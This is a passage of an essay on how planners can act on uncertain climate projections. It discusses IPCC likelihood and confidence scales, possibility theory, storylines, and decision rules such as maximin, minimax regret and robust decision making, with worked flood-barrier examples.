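What people can foresee depends on what they know. Winsberg (2026), in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, describes a public archive of climate model output that offers daily rainfall for Bangladesh to the end of the century. The accompanying information gives the model's name, the scenario and the units, but doesn't mention that many models put the monsoon rains in the wrong place or that their seasonal totals can be wrong by more than 50%. The people who publish these figures could foresee such errors, but a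 health researcher who downloads them could hardly do so.

Winsberg's main example is a Canadian project on whether air filters are a cost-effective way to prevent childhood asthma. The team needed pollution levels for each of Canada's 296 census divisions over about 12 years. Since no reliable projection of wildfire smoke existed at that scale, they took a figure from a study of the United States and assumed that smoke would increase by 5.5%, with a range from 0% to 11%. Winsberg calls this arguably the most reasonable choice given the evidence, and praises the team's openness about the model's limits.

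Yet the projection might still do harm by suggesting that worse smoke is unavoidable, when deliberate burning of undergrowth and other forest management might reduce it. Under the idea of representational risk, the funders who encouraged the team to include climate change would share responsibility for that harm. Winsberg says that funders increasingly *require* such projections, but this seems too strong for some of the funding calls quoted in the paper. In one, for example, the US National Institutes of Health only encourages research on climate and health.

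Frigg and colleagues describe similar pressure on the UKCP09 scientists, who had to deliver products that the project had specified before any published method could produce them. It would be unfair to blame only these scientists for a flood scheme that relied too heavily on the results.

### Unequal stakes

A danger can still be worth acting on before a model can describe it accurately. Smith and Stern point out that a coffee cup dropped from a great height onto a hard floor will shatter, although nobody can compute how many pieces it will break into or where they will land. They argue that a world 6°C warmer would likewise be extremely harmful, even though scientists can't describe it in detail. Frigg and colleagues, who reject the UKCP09 probabilities, agree that knowing roughly what is likely to happen may be reason enough "not to go there".

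Even a fairly small probability of grave harm justifies action if avoiding the harm costs much less than suffering it, and one may be able to show that the probability is large enough without knowing its value. Smith and Stern note that financial regulators focus on losses with more than a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a year. Scientists who doubt the details of projections for 2100 can still agree that the chance of serious harm from emissions by then is well above 1 in 200. The comparison is loose, since the regulators' figure applies to a single year, but it illustrates that a decision may not need a precise probability.

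Uncertainty can also make the expected damage larger. Suppose damage grows with the square of warming. If the planet is certain to warm by 3°C, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to warm by 1.5°C or 4.5°C, the average warming is still 3°C, but the average damage is 11.25 units. People who oppose action therefore have to show that the risk is small, and disagreement among the models doesn't show that.

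The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He began with uncertainty about how widely outcomes are spread. Under a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the centre is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we know the centre but have to estimate the spread from only four observations, the standard calculation raises that chance to about 1 in 270. The distribution then has a "fat tail", which means that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

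Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. If future consumption is $c$, the value of an extra unit is $c^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a positive number that expresses how strongly people dislike risk. Writing $y$ for the logarithm of $c$, the expected value of one more unit in the future is

$$E[c^{-\eta}]=\int e^{-\eta y}\,p(y)\,dy$$

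As $y$ falls towards catastrophe, the first term grows exponentially. If $p(y)$ is a bell curve, it shrinks even faster and the total is finite, but if it has a fat tail, it shrinks too slowly and the total is infinite. Taken literally, this result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

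He did not take the infinity literally. Limiting how bad a catastrophe can be removes it, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen, and observations provide little basis for setting it. He concluded that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate policy gives a false impression of precision if it leaves out the extremes.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Neither condition is an established fact about the climate or people's preferences. An infinite loss would also justify unlimited spending on any other threat with such a tail, so a government could not use the theorem to decide which threat to tackle first. Robert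 Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once the possible loss has a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. In his view, the case for strict policy depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

These criticisms refute the infinite result but not the simpler argument. Smith and Stern mention the mathematician Émile Borel, who held that people should treat sufficiently improbable events as impossible, however grave the consequences. Even someone who accepts Borel's rule has reason to act on climate change, because the probability of serious harm isn't vanishingly small.

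Weitzman's result also offers less protection against a wrong model than his phrase "structural uncertainty" suggests. In his formal argument, he assumes a family of distributions and treats only one number, the spread, as unknown. In climate modeling terms, this is closer to parameter uncertainty.

### Cutting emissions and choosing the height of a barrier

The argument from unequal stakes works best when knowing the direction of an effect is enough to guide the choice. Lower emissions mean less warming, and less warming reduces many dangers at once, including some that no model represents. A government doesn't need to know which valley will flood to benefit from cutting emissions. Some of the uncertainty is also lopsided. Smith and Stern note that warming can set off natural processes that release more greenhouse gas, while they know of no proposed process that would keep removing it in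 a comparable way.

Suppose each extra metre of a flood barrier costs 2 and a flood costs 100, so the next metre is worth building if it lowers the chance of a flood by more than 0.02. In one model, the chance is 0.2 at the present height and each extra metre divides it by four. In another, the chance is 0.4 and each extra metre halves it. Raising the barrier is worthwhile under both models, but by 2 metres under the first and 4 under the second.

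The stakes are no longer very unequal. If the second model is right, choosing 2 metres has an expected cost 3.5 higher than choosing 4. If the first is right, choosing 4 metres has an expected cost about 2.8 higher than choosing 2. The severity of a flood is a good reason to build something, but it gives the engineer little help in choosing between 2 and 4 metres. For that she needs the local probabilities, which the models predict least reliably.

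Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith (2010) argue in *Adaptation to Global Warming* that climate models lack forecasting skill at the scale on which communities have to adapt. They say that because we don't know what adaptation will involve, we can't assume it will be cheaper than cutting emissions. In a reply on RealClimate, *What we do not know in terms of adaptation*, the climate scientist rasmus (2011) argues that local projections can be useful if scientists analyse their uncertainties and test the methods on past changes, but accepts that the paper makes a strong case for cutting emissions.

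A government still has to decide how far and how fast to cut emissions, and this decision partly shares the difficulty with the barrier. Each further cut costs money, and economists who disagree about the damage from warming will recommend stopping at different points. Smith and Stern add that a target such as a 50% chance of staying below 2°C also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which climate science can't settle. But a government can start cutting before it settles the final target and adjust the pace as it learns more, whereas an engineer has to specify the barrier's height before the builders pour the concrete.

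## Ranges, storylines and graded confidence in place of one probability

The engineer who has to set a barrier's height cannot wait for a probability reliable enough to bet on. In the meantime, modellers can give her statements that claim less than the UKCP09 figures did and may be easier to defend.

### Keeping the range and lowering its probability

The smallest change is to keep the models' range but trust it less, as the IPCC did for global temperature in 2013. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) describes the method. Each model in an international collection supplied one figure for warming by 2100 if emissions continue to rise unabated. The IPCC fitted a bell curve to these figures and took the middle 90% of it, which ran from 2.6°C to 4.8°C above the late twentieth century. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but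 it called this range only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%.

They did this because the models share faults. All have the same limits on computing power, use the same small stock of simplified formulas, and fit observations partly because they were tuned on the twentieth century. The relabelling puts up to 24 percentage points more probability outside the range.

The 24% figure depends on the wording of the IPCC's likelihood scale as well as on those faults. That scale has no term between "very likely" and "likely", so an author who thinks the range deserves 85% and one who thinks it deserves 70% will choose the same word. Thompson and colleagues call 24% an imprecise lower bound on the extra uncertainty for local projections, since models perform best on global temperature. Their reasoning about local projections is sound, but the figure is less secure than it looks, because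 "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100% and so is strictly compatible with no reduction at all.

The adjustment can still change a decision. Suppose a design fails if warming exceeds 4.8°C. The models' bell curve puts the chance of that at 5%. If only 66% of the probability lies inside the range and the rest is split equally between the two sides, the chance is 17%. But the IPCC did not state how the rest is split, so the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 34%. In the earlier example, the better barrier changed at 10%. The planner therefore shouldn't rely on the 5%, but she still can't tell which barrier to build.

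The adjustment often does not reach her. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues point out in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* that researchers who study the effects of warming typically take their inputs from inside the model range, for example by choosing a "high", a "medium" and a "low" run. Their results then leave out the outcomes outside that range that the IPCC had allowed for.

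Thompson and colleagues want to replace the IPCC's informal discussions with a formal procedure called structured expert elicitation. In the informal discussions, participants may defer to senior colleagues, and outsiders cannot follow the reasoning. They propose following the example of a Dutch study of how far houses should be from chemical plants. Nobody had direct data on the doses that kill people, and extrapolating from animals was doubtful. The organisers interviewed 27 toxicologists, about five for each chemical, using questions designed to reduce overconfidence. They also asked questions with known answers and gave more weight to the experts who did well on them. From the responses, they produced a single curve for each chemical relating exposure to the risk of death.

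Applied to climate, the procedure would use model runs, physical theory, records of past climates and knowledge of how modellers built their models. The experts might shift the range or extend it on one side only, rather than simply widen it.

The philosopher Gregor Betz is more sceptical. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) uses the term "guru fallacy" for inferring a probability from expert opinion without evidence that the experts are competent on that particular question. In one study of a possible shutdown of Atlantic currents, the experts' stated beliefs violated the rules of probability. Testing experts on questions with known answers helps only partly, because an oceanographer may do very well on questions about the past thirty years and still have no idea what the Antarctic ice will do in the next eighty.

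### Possibilities without probabilities

Katzav and colleagues argue that scientists should offer a probability distribution for the future climate only if it matches the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Weather forecasters can show this match from their record, and astronomers can sometimes show it from the theory of gravitation, which lets them work out how much their simplifications matter. Projections for 2100 have neither kind of support, so Katzav and colleagues prefer to give no distribution. They also describe a fallback, in which a diverse group of experts offers its best distribution and states that the distribution is unreliable to an unknown degree. A quick check, which they take from Wendy Parker, is to ask whether the scientists themselves believe the distribution once they have read its caveats.

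A low probability such as 1% can also hide whether scientists know that an event is rare or do not know whether it can happen. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* compares a supervolcanic eruption with the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs. Scientists can give an eruption before 2100 a low probability because they know that such eruptions are rare, but they do not yet know whether the climate system can produce a large rise in sea level from collapsing ice cliffs this century.

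Betz sorts outcomes into those that scientists have shown to be consistent with current knowledge, those they have shown to be inconsistent with it, and those that someone has proposed but no one has confirmed as possible or ruled out. His main example is the IPCC's 2001 report, which based its range for sea-level rise entirely on climate models that left out a key process, the melting of the polar ice sheets. A reader who treated any rise above that range as impossible would have confused a lack of evidence for it with evidence against it.

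Showing that an outcome is possible is difficult. Betz holds that a model run does so only if all the assumptions behind it are jointly consistent with what scientists know. Every climate model contains assumptions they know to be false, so models could hardly establish any possibility by this standard. Katzav proposes a weaker standard, under which an outcome counts as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits knowledge that at least roughly captures the circumstances and mechanisms at work. By this test, very simple models could not establish that carbon emissions may delay the next ice age by a given time, but later models that crudely represented the climate in three dimensions could. Katzav's standard is more usable, but someone still has to judge whether a model is close enough, which is much the same as judging whether it is adequate for its purpose.

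Possibilities can also have degrees. In possibility theory, each outcome gets a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and the possibility $\Pi$ of "A or B" is simply the larger of the two:

$$\Pi(A\cup B)=\max\{\Pi(A),\Pi(B)\}$$

If each model run counts as a vote, a result that appears in ten runs looks more probable than it would after one, because the probabilities of separate outcomes add up. Degrees of possibility are not summed in this way, so once one run establishes that an outcome is fully possible, nine more runs with the same result change nothing. This is an advantage when all ten runs may share an error.

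Gonéri Le Cozannet and others applied possibility theory in 2017 to sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. They assigned a possibility of 1 to rises of 0.52 to 0.98 metres, the IPCC's "likely" range. Rises outside that range got at most 0.34, because "likely" leaves up to a 34% probability of falling outside it. They found three candidates for the maximum rise in the literature, 1.5, 2 and 5 metres, and weighted them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Only the 5-metre maximum allows a rise above 2 metres, so the possibility there is at most 0.034, a tenth of 0.34. Katzav objects that these numbers are really upper limits on probabilities, so the method still depends on the IPCC range, which it was supposed to avoid. He adds that an outcome that may have a 34% chance is fully possible in any sense that matters to a planner.

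The candidates of 1.5 and 5 metres also show how hard it is to bound the worst case. To rule out an outcome, scientists have to exclude every way it could come about, including ways they have not thought of. Betz illustrates this with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Its safety group argued that no consistent physical theory allowed the machine to create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but notes that the argument covered only the theories physicists had articulated.

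A planner who prepares for every outcome that nobody has ruled out may find no upper limit, but one who prepares only for outcomes shown to be possible repeats the mistake of 2001. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) proposes telling users which type of possibility each outcome is, and accepts that standard decision rules may not work with such information. *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (Betz 2009) concludes that emissions should fall even faster because there is no firm upper limit on warming. This helps a government decide about emissions, but an engineer cannot use it to decide how high to build.

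Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that reading climate models as showing only what is possible throws away knowledge. Old projections of global temperature were quite accurate, so someone who started with no opinion about how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide should have moved towards the models' figures. Dethier also points to studies of what caused past warming. Researchers match the observed changes to the pattern each cause would produce, which they usually get from climate models. On the possibilist reading, such studies show only that humans have possibly warmed the planet.

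Katzav replies that his complaint is that scientists often cannot tell what a model's successes imply for a different prediction, not that models simplify. Around 2010, for instance, researchers could make the Atlantic overturning circulation collapse in climate models only by adding about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. The models' good record on global temperature was no evidence about whether they simulated such a collapse correctly.

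Each philosopher seems right about his own example, which favours deciding separately for each quantity whether to give a probability. Dethier thinks critics should have to identify the predictions that deserve no probability, but Katzav thinks those who give probabilities should have to justify them, because poorly understood natural variability affects nearly every prediction. For local rain and winds, the poor record described earlier supports Katzav.

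### Storylines

A range of possibilities gives a planner little idea of how a bad outcome would unfold. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) recommends describing a single, physically consistent course of events without assigning it a probability. The modeller starts with a set of conditions, such as a particular shift in the winds, and uses models and physical reasoning to work out what would follow. The result is a conditional statement about how the local climate will change if the atmosphere responds in a particular way. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP, 2019) likewise treats a storyline as plausible only under its stated assumptions.

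The approach suits changes in atmospheric circulation, where models disagree most. *Communicating uncertainty in circulation aspects of climate change* (Shepherd, 2017) notes that deriving probabilities for circulation from a collection of models generally produces wide ranges and low confidence.

Giuseppe Zappa and Theodore Shepherd applied it to winter rain around the Mediterranean. According to the University of Reading's *Storylines of regional climate change*, some models project more drying at 2°C of global warming than others do at 4°C. Much of the difference comes from distant parts of the climate that steer the region's winds, such as how much the upper air over the tropics warms and whether the winter vortex high above the Arctic strengthens. Zappa and Shepherd built a separate storyline for each combination of these changes. Some invented figures show why this can be more useful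 than an average. Suppose rain falls by 3% for each degree of global warming in storyline A and by 8% in storyline B:

| | 2°C of global warming | 4°C of global warming |
|---|---|---|
| Storyline A | −6% | −12% |
| Storyline B | −16% | −32% |
| Average | −11% | −22% |

A water company that plans for the average at 2°C prepares for an 11% loss, which occurs in neither storyline. With the storylines, it can check whether its reservoirs would be adequate after a 16% loss, and it knows which distant changes to watch for. It still doesn't know how likely storyline B is, which is the most important thing for it to know if a bigger reservoir is expensive.

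When storylines or ranges come without likelihoods, users may supply their own. Betz gives an example from German energy policy. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion, depending on the scenario. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the responsible minister concluded from the report that this was enough. The case is only indirect evidence because it involved cost scenarios, not climate storylines, but a minister could pick a convenient storyline just as easily.

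Vivid detail can make a storyline seem more likely than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, even though it cannot be. A storyline with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 33% chance of happening in full. Scientists also often choose storylines because the consequences would be severe, so if three out of four storylines end in drought, that does not mean the chance of drought is 75%.

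### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC tries to report both how probable a finding is and how good the evidence for it is. Its likelihood terms stand for probabilities, such as above 99% for "virtually certain". Its confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and reflect the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Each chapter's team weighs and discusses the studies, then chooses the terms. It may call an outcome "likely" with "medium confidence", for example.

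It is unclear how the likelihood and confidence scales fit together. *Assessing the Quality of Regional Climate Information* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Dessai and colleagues, 2021) reports James Risbey and Milind Kandlikar's 2007 criticism that the scales were supposed to separate probabilities based on frequencies from experts' degrees of belief, but that nobody can clearly separate the two for model results. The 2013 temperature range illustrates the problem. Its likelihood was lowered because of doubts about the quality of the models, which sounds like a matter of confidence. The same evidence could have been reported as "very likely, medium confidence". A reader who sees a lowered likelihood beside a modest confidence rating can't tell whether the same doubt has been counted twice.

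When Risbey and Kandlikar wrote, the IPCC also defined confidence in numbers, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. It dropped those numbers in 2010, which ended an obvious overlap with the likelihood scale but left users without a way to combine the two. Suppose a planner reads that a range is "likely", meaning at least 66% probable, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the evidence behind this is sound. If she doesn't know how probable the range is when the evidence is unsound, she can count on a probability of only $0.8\times0.66$, or about 53%. She also has to estimate the 80% herself, because the IPCC no longer attaches numbers to confidence.

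Katzav and colleagues go further and think grading confidence in a probability range misleads people into believing that scientists can measure how far to trust it. That seems too harsh, because the grades only rank findings, and a planner who has to choose between two projections is better off knowing which has stronger evidence.

In practice, people may misread "low confidence" as "unlikely". The IPCC's 2021 report stated that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out", and gave this low confidence because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly. In Betz's terms, this is a possibility that nobody has excluded. A designer of sea defences who discards it as improbable mistakes the experts' lack of knowledge for evidence that such a rise is unlikely.

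### How the IPCC handled the hot models

In 2021 the IPCC also had to deal with the hot models, which extended the top of the model range. Their climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ran as high as 5.6°C. If the IPCC had used the spread of the models as the range of uncertainty, these few would have raised its global projections.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report instead estimated sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, as Katzav describes. These were studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, the warming that instruments have recorded, reconstructions of ancient climates, and "emergent constraints", which are relationships across many models between something scientists can observe today and future warming. The report's best estimate was 3°C, with a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. It then used this estimate and the observed warming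 to narrow the projections of global temperature, giving less weight to hot models. It labelled the resulting temperature ranges "very likely", which the 2013 report had not done. For rain and snow, it still lowered the probability of the model range, as in 2013.

Combining evidence narrows a range quickly if the pieces are independent. Suppose sensitivities of 3°C and 5.5°C start out equally probable, and three kinds of evidence each fit the lower value four times as well. Together they favour the lower value by $4\times4\times4=64$ to 1, so the higher value has a chance of about 1.5%. If all three depend on the same faulty assumption, they are worth little more than one piece, and the higher value has a chance of up to 20%. The width of the final range therefore depends on a judgement about shared errors, as it did in 2013, although some of this evidence comes from outside the climate models.

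Katzav objects to the narrowing because he thinks it unwise to play down the extremes of a collection of models that probably explores too few of them. He also doubts that scientists can put probabilities on sensitivity, since they cannot list every hypothesis that would explain the data equally well. This second argument is too strong, because it would count against almost any probability drawn from indirect evidence. The hot models failed a test on global temperature, which is about as relevant as a test on past data can be, because the IPCC was projecting the same quantity.

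Katzav's argument is stronger for regional rainfall, because a model that reproduces recent warming well may still project rainfall poorly. Researchers can still use a hot model by asking how heavy the rain becomes once the planet has warmed by 2°C or 3°C, whatever the year. The hot model reaches those temperatures too early, but its rainfall projections at each temperature may be as good as any other model's. An engineer planning drains can then use the IPCC's narrowed range to estimate when the planet will reach that temperature. The IPCC's 2021 report also included very high warming as a low-likelihood storyline, so that planners could still test their designs against it.

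## Decision rules that do not need a trusted probability

A planner who trusts none of the available probabilities can still calculate what each plan would cost under each model. Statisticians, economists and engineers have proposed several rules for choosing a plan from these costs. The rules often lead to different choices, and a small table can show why.

### Four plans and four answers

Suppose three rival models project a small, a medium and a large rise in sea level, and a city is considering four plans. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including construction and flood damage, under each model.

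| Plan | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Medium barrier | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Large barrier | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Start small and keep land to extend | 20 | 40 | 95 |

Under the last plan, the city builds a modest defence and keeps the land beside it free, so that it can extend the defence if the sea rises quickly.

If the city trusts probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for the three rises, it can use the expected-value rule. Doing nothing costs $0.8\times0+0.15\times40+0.05\times200=16$ on average. Starting small costs 26.75, the medium barrier 33 and the large one 80, so the city should do nothing. But 10 of that 16 comes from the 5% chance of a large rise, and the city probably has least reason to trust that probability.

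A planner with no reason to favour any model might weight all three equally. The medium barrier then has the lowest average cost, at 50, compared with about 52 for starting small. But equal weights depend on how one counts the models, much as the odds on a coin's size depended on whether one started from its diameter or its area. If a second team publishes a near-copy of the small-rise model, small rises get half the weight. The average cost falls to 43.75 for starting small and 45 for the medium barrier, so the planner's choice changes even though nobody has learned anything new about sea level rise.

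The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses no weights. The planner picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. The highest costs in the four rows are 200, 90, 80 and 95, so she builds the large barrier.

Minimax regret doesn't use weights either, but it compares each plan with what the planner would have done had she known which model was right. The regret of plan $a$ under model $m$ is its extra cost over the cheapest plan for that model:

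$$R(a,m)=C(a,m)-\min_b C(b,m)$$

The cheapest plans cost 0, 30 and 80 under the three models. Subtracting these gives the regrets:

| Plan | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 120 | 120 |
| Medium barrier | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Large barrier | 80 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Start small | 20 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The planner chooses to start small because that plan has the smallest maximum regret. It isn't the cheapest plan under any of the three models, but it never costs much more than the cheapest one.

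Cautious rules are commonly criticized for costing too much, and maximin deserves the criticism. Compared with the medium barrier, the large one saves 10 if the rise is large and wastes 50 if it isn't. On expected value, it is worth building only if a large rise is more than 83% likely, and few people who build it for safety believe that. Minimax regret is less open to this criticism because it also counts overspending as a mistake.

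However, minimax regret has an odd flaw of its own, because removing a plan that was never in contention can change which plan is best under the rule. Suppose the law forbids doing nothing, so the city drops that plan. The cheapest remaining plan under a small rise costs 20 instead of 0, which lowers every remaining plan's regret in that column. The largest regret falls to 10 for the medium barrier and 15 for starting small, so the city should now build the medium barrier.

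Both rules are also very sensitive to which models the planner includes. If she leaves out the large-rise model, maximin leads to the medium barrier and minimax regret to doing nothing. She could also add a more extreme model. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, but more than 15 metres by 2300 in a "reasonable worst-case scenario" with unstable ice sheets. Suppose the planner adds a model in which the sea overwhelms all four plans and does 500 of damage on top of construction costs. The worst costs are then 500, 530, 580 and 520, and maximin leads to doing nothing, because money spent on defences is wasted in that future. Minimax regret still leads to starting small.

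So a planner who gives up probabilities still has to judge which models belong in the table. Under these two rules, a barely credible model counts as much as a well-supported one.

### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

In 2013, the philosopher and economist Brian Hill proposed a rule that lies between trusting one set of weights and ignoring weights. The planner arranges probability distributions in nested sets. The smallest set might hold only her best estimate. Each larger set adds distributions she finds less convincing, so she is more confident that it contains the right one. The stakes of the decision determine which set she must use.

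In a cautious version of the rule, she then works out the expected cost of each plan under every distribution in the set, and picks the plan whose highest expected cost is lowest. Suppose her best estimate is the 80%, 15% and 5% used above. A wider set adds a distribution of 60%, 25% and 15%, and a still wider one adds 20%, 30% and 50%. The widest contains every possible distribution. The table shows each plan's highest expected cost:

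| Stakes | Do nothing | Medium barrier | Large barrier | Start small | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: best estimate only | 16 | 33 | 80 | 26.75 | Do nothing |
| Moderate: two distributions | 40 | 39 | 80 | 36.25 | Start small |
| High: three distributions | 112 | 60 | 80 | 63.5 | Medium barrier |
| Extreme: every distribution | 200 | 90 | 80 | 95 | Large barrier |

Each of the four plans ranks first at some level. The planner uses the ordinary expected-value rule at the top of the table and maximin at the bottom.

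In 2017 Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill applied this idea to the IPCC's scales of likelihood and confidence. This gives the confidence grades a use in decisions, which they otherwise lack. Scientists judge how confident they are in each set of probabilities, and the public or its representatives judge how much confidence a decision of this importance requires. This division of labour seems right, since expertise in oceanography doesn't settle how cautious to be about London.

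To use the rule, though, a planner needs several ranges for the same quantity, from a narrow one that scientists hold with little confidence to wider ones they hold with more, but the IPCC usually gives one range with one confidence grade. The stakes may also be hard to judge without relying on the models. In the cost table, doing nothing looks dangerous only because of the large-rise model. A planner who dismisses that model will conclude that the stakes are modest, because doing nothing then costs at most 40, and will see no reason to consult the wider sets that include it.

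### Allowing for the possibility that every model is wrong

Hill's rule still requires somebody to write down the wider sets. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for a decision-maker who has a list of serious models and suspects that none of them is correct. She values a plan $f$ by

$$V(f)=\min_{p}\Big[E_p[u(f)]+d(p)\Big],\qquad\text{where}\quad d(p)=\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)$$

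and chooses the plan with the highest value. $Q$ is the set of models she takes seriously, which the paper calls "structured" because they rest on theory or evidence. Each model $q$ in it gives a probability to every possible future. The distribution $p$ can be any at all, including "unstructured" ones that no scientist has proposed or could explain.

Here $u(f)$ is how good the plan's result would be in future $f$, and $E_p[u(f)]$ is its expected value if the distribution $p$ is right. The function $c(p,q)$ measures how far $p$ is from the model $q$ and is zero when they are the same, so $d(p)$ is the distance from $p$ to the nearest model in $Q$. The minimum over $p$ picks the distribution for which the sum of the plan's expected value and this distance is lowest.

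The planner can imagine an opponent who wants the plan to fail and can distort the probabilities, but who faces a penalty that grows as they move away from every serious model. The most convenient penalty is $\lambda R(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the opponent's distribution and $q$ is the closest serious model. $R$ is relative entropy, the measure that Frigg and colleagues used to compare the Freshman's forecasts with the truth. The number $\lambda$ sets how steep the penalty is, so a low $\lambda$ represents a planner who is very afraid that her models are wrong. If $\lambda$ is infinite, the opponent can't leave the list of serious models, and the planner guards against the worst model on it.

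For a single model, the opponent's best move has an exact solution. If plan $f$ costs $C_i$ in future $i$, its cost after adjustment is

$$\lambda\,\ln\sum_i q_i\,e^{C_i/\lambda}$$

Take the trusted weights of 80%, 15% and 5% as the only model, and set $\lambda=100$. If the plan is to do nothing, the opponent raises the chance of a large rise from 5% to about 27%. This lifts the expected cost from 16 to 59.5, but the penalty takes back 26.3, so the adjusted cost is 33.2. If the plan is to start small, a large rise does less harm, so the opponent gains less by making it more likely, and the adjusted cost is only 28.5. Repeating this for other values of $\lambda$ gives:

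| $\lambda$ | Do nothing | Medium barrier | Large barrier | Start small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 16.0 | 33.0 | 80.0 | 26.8 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 80.0 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 140.1 | 43.4 | 80.0 | 44.1 |
| 2 | 194.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 89.0 |

As the planner's fear grows, her choice moves from doing nothing to starting small, then to the medium barrier and finally the large one. The order is the same as with Hill's rule, but she has to supply only one model and one number.

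The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about rational preference, which support the form of the formula but don't determine whether $\lambda$ should be 100 or 20. The number has no obvious meaning outside the units of the table. A planner could make it easier to interpret by asking what the opponent does at each value, and whether a 27% chance of a large rise is worth worrying about, but then she is judging probabilities again.

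The "protective belt" that the paper describes also has a gap. With relative entropy, the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome the model rules out. Suppose every model in $Q$ omits the collapse of ice cliffs, and so gives zero probability to a rise of more than 2 metres. The opponent then can't use such a rise, however low $\lambda$ is. Models that end in a bell curve avoid this formally, since they give every height at least some tiny probability. Even so, the rule protects best against wrong probabilities for futures the models already include.

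### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

All the rules so far start from a finished list of plans. In practice, planners can invent a better plan once they see how the existing ones go wrong. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, built a method around this, which they call robust decision making. It is a procedure and not a formula:

1. The people responsible propose a plan and state what would count as failure, such as a flood or a large overspend.
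2. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of model versions, which differ in their parameters, assumptions and sometimes their structure.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

Probabilities come in only at the end, when someone has to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter.

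To apply this reversal to the cost table, an analyst can vary the chance of a large rise from 0 to 100%, keeping small and medium rises in their original ratio of 16 to 3. Doing nothing is cheapest on average when that chance is below about 14%. Starting small is cheapest from there up to about 58%, then the medium barrier up to about 83%, and the large barrier above that. To justify starting small, a planner therefore only needs grounds for thinking that the chance is between about 14% and 58%. Physical reasoning or expert judgement may provide those grounds even when no model's exact figure can be trusted.

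If the evidence supports only a range of 5% to 30%, which includes the 14% boundary, it doesn't settle whether she should start small or do nothing. She can still compare the two possible mistakes. Starting small wastes about 11 if the chance is really 5%, while doing nothing wastes about 20 if it is really 30%.

In 2018 Ryan Sriver, Lempert and others applied the procedure to the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to strengthen its facilities against extreme floods at their next upgrade. They first identified the future conditions in which strengthening would pass a cost-benefit test, then asked whether sea-level projections and other evidence made those conditions likely enough. For comparison, they also did a conventional analysis, which starts by combining all the evidence into one probability distribution. The two methods led to similar recommendations, so this case does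 not show that robust decision making produces better choices. But robust decision making did give the port different information, because managers could see which conditions the investment depended on and dispute the evidence for each one separately.

Because the method relies on ensembles, it can't test a plan against a process that every model version omits, and the share of runs in which a plan fails is not the probability that the plan will fail.

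### The Thames plan as an adaptive pathway

Starting small has low costs in the table because the city can extend the defence later. Planners call this strategy an adaptive pathway, which is a sequence of measures with agreed conditions for moving to the next measure or switching to a different sequence. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is the best-known example. According to GIZ (2024), Germany's development agency, work on it began in 2003. Engineers had designed the Thames Barrier for 60 years of use, based on early-1970s assumptions about the climate, and a major change to the defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years.

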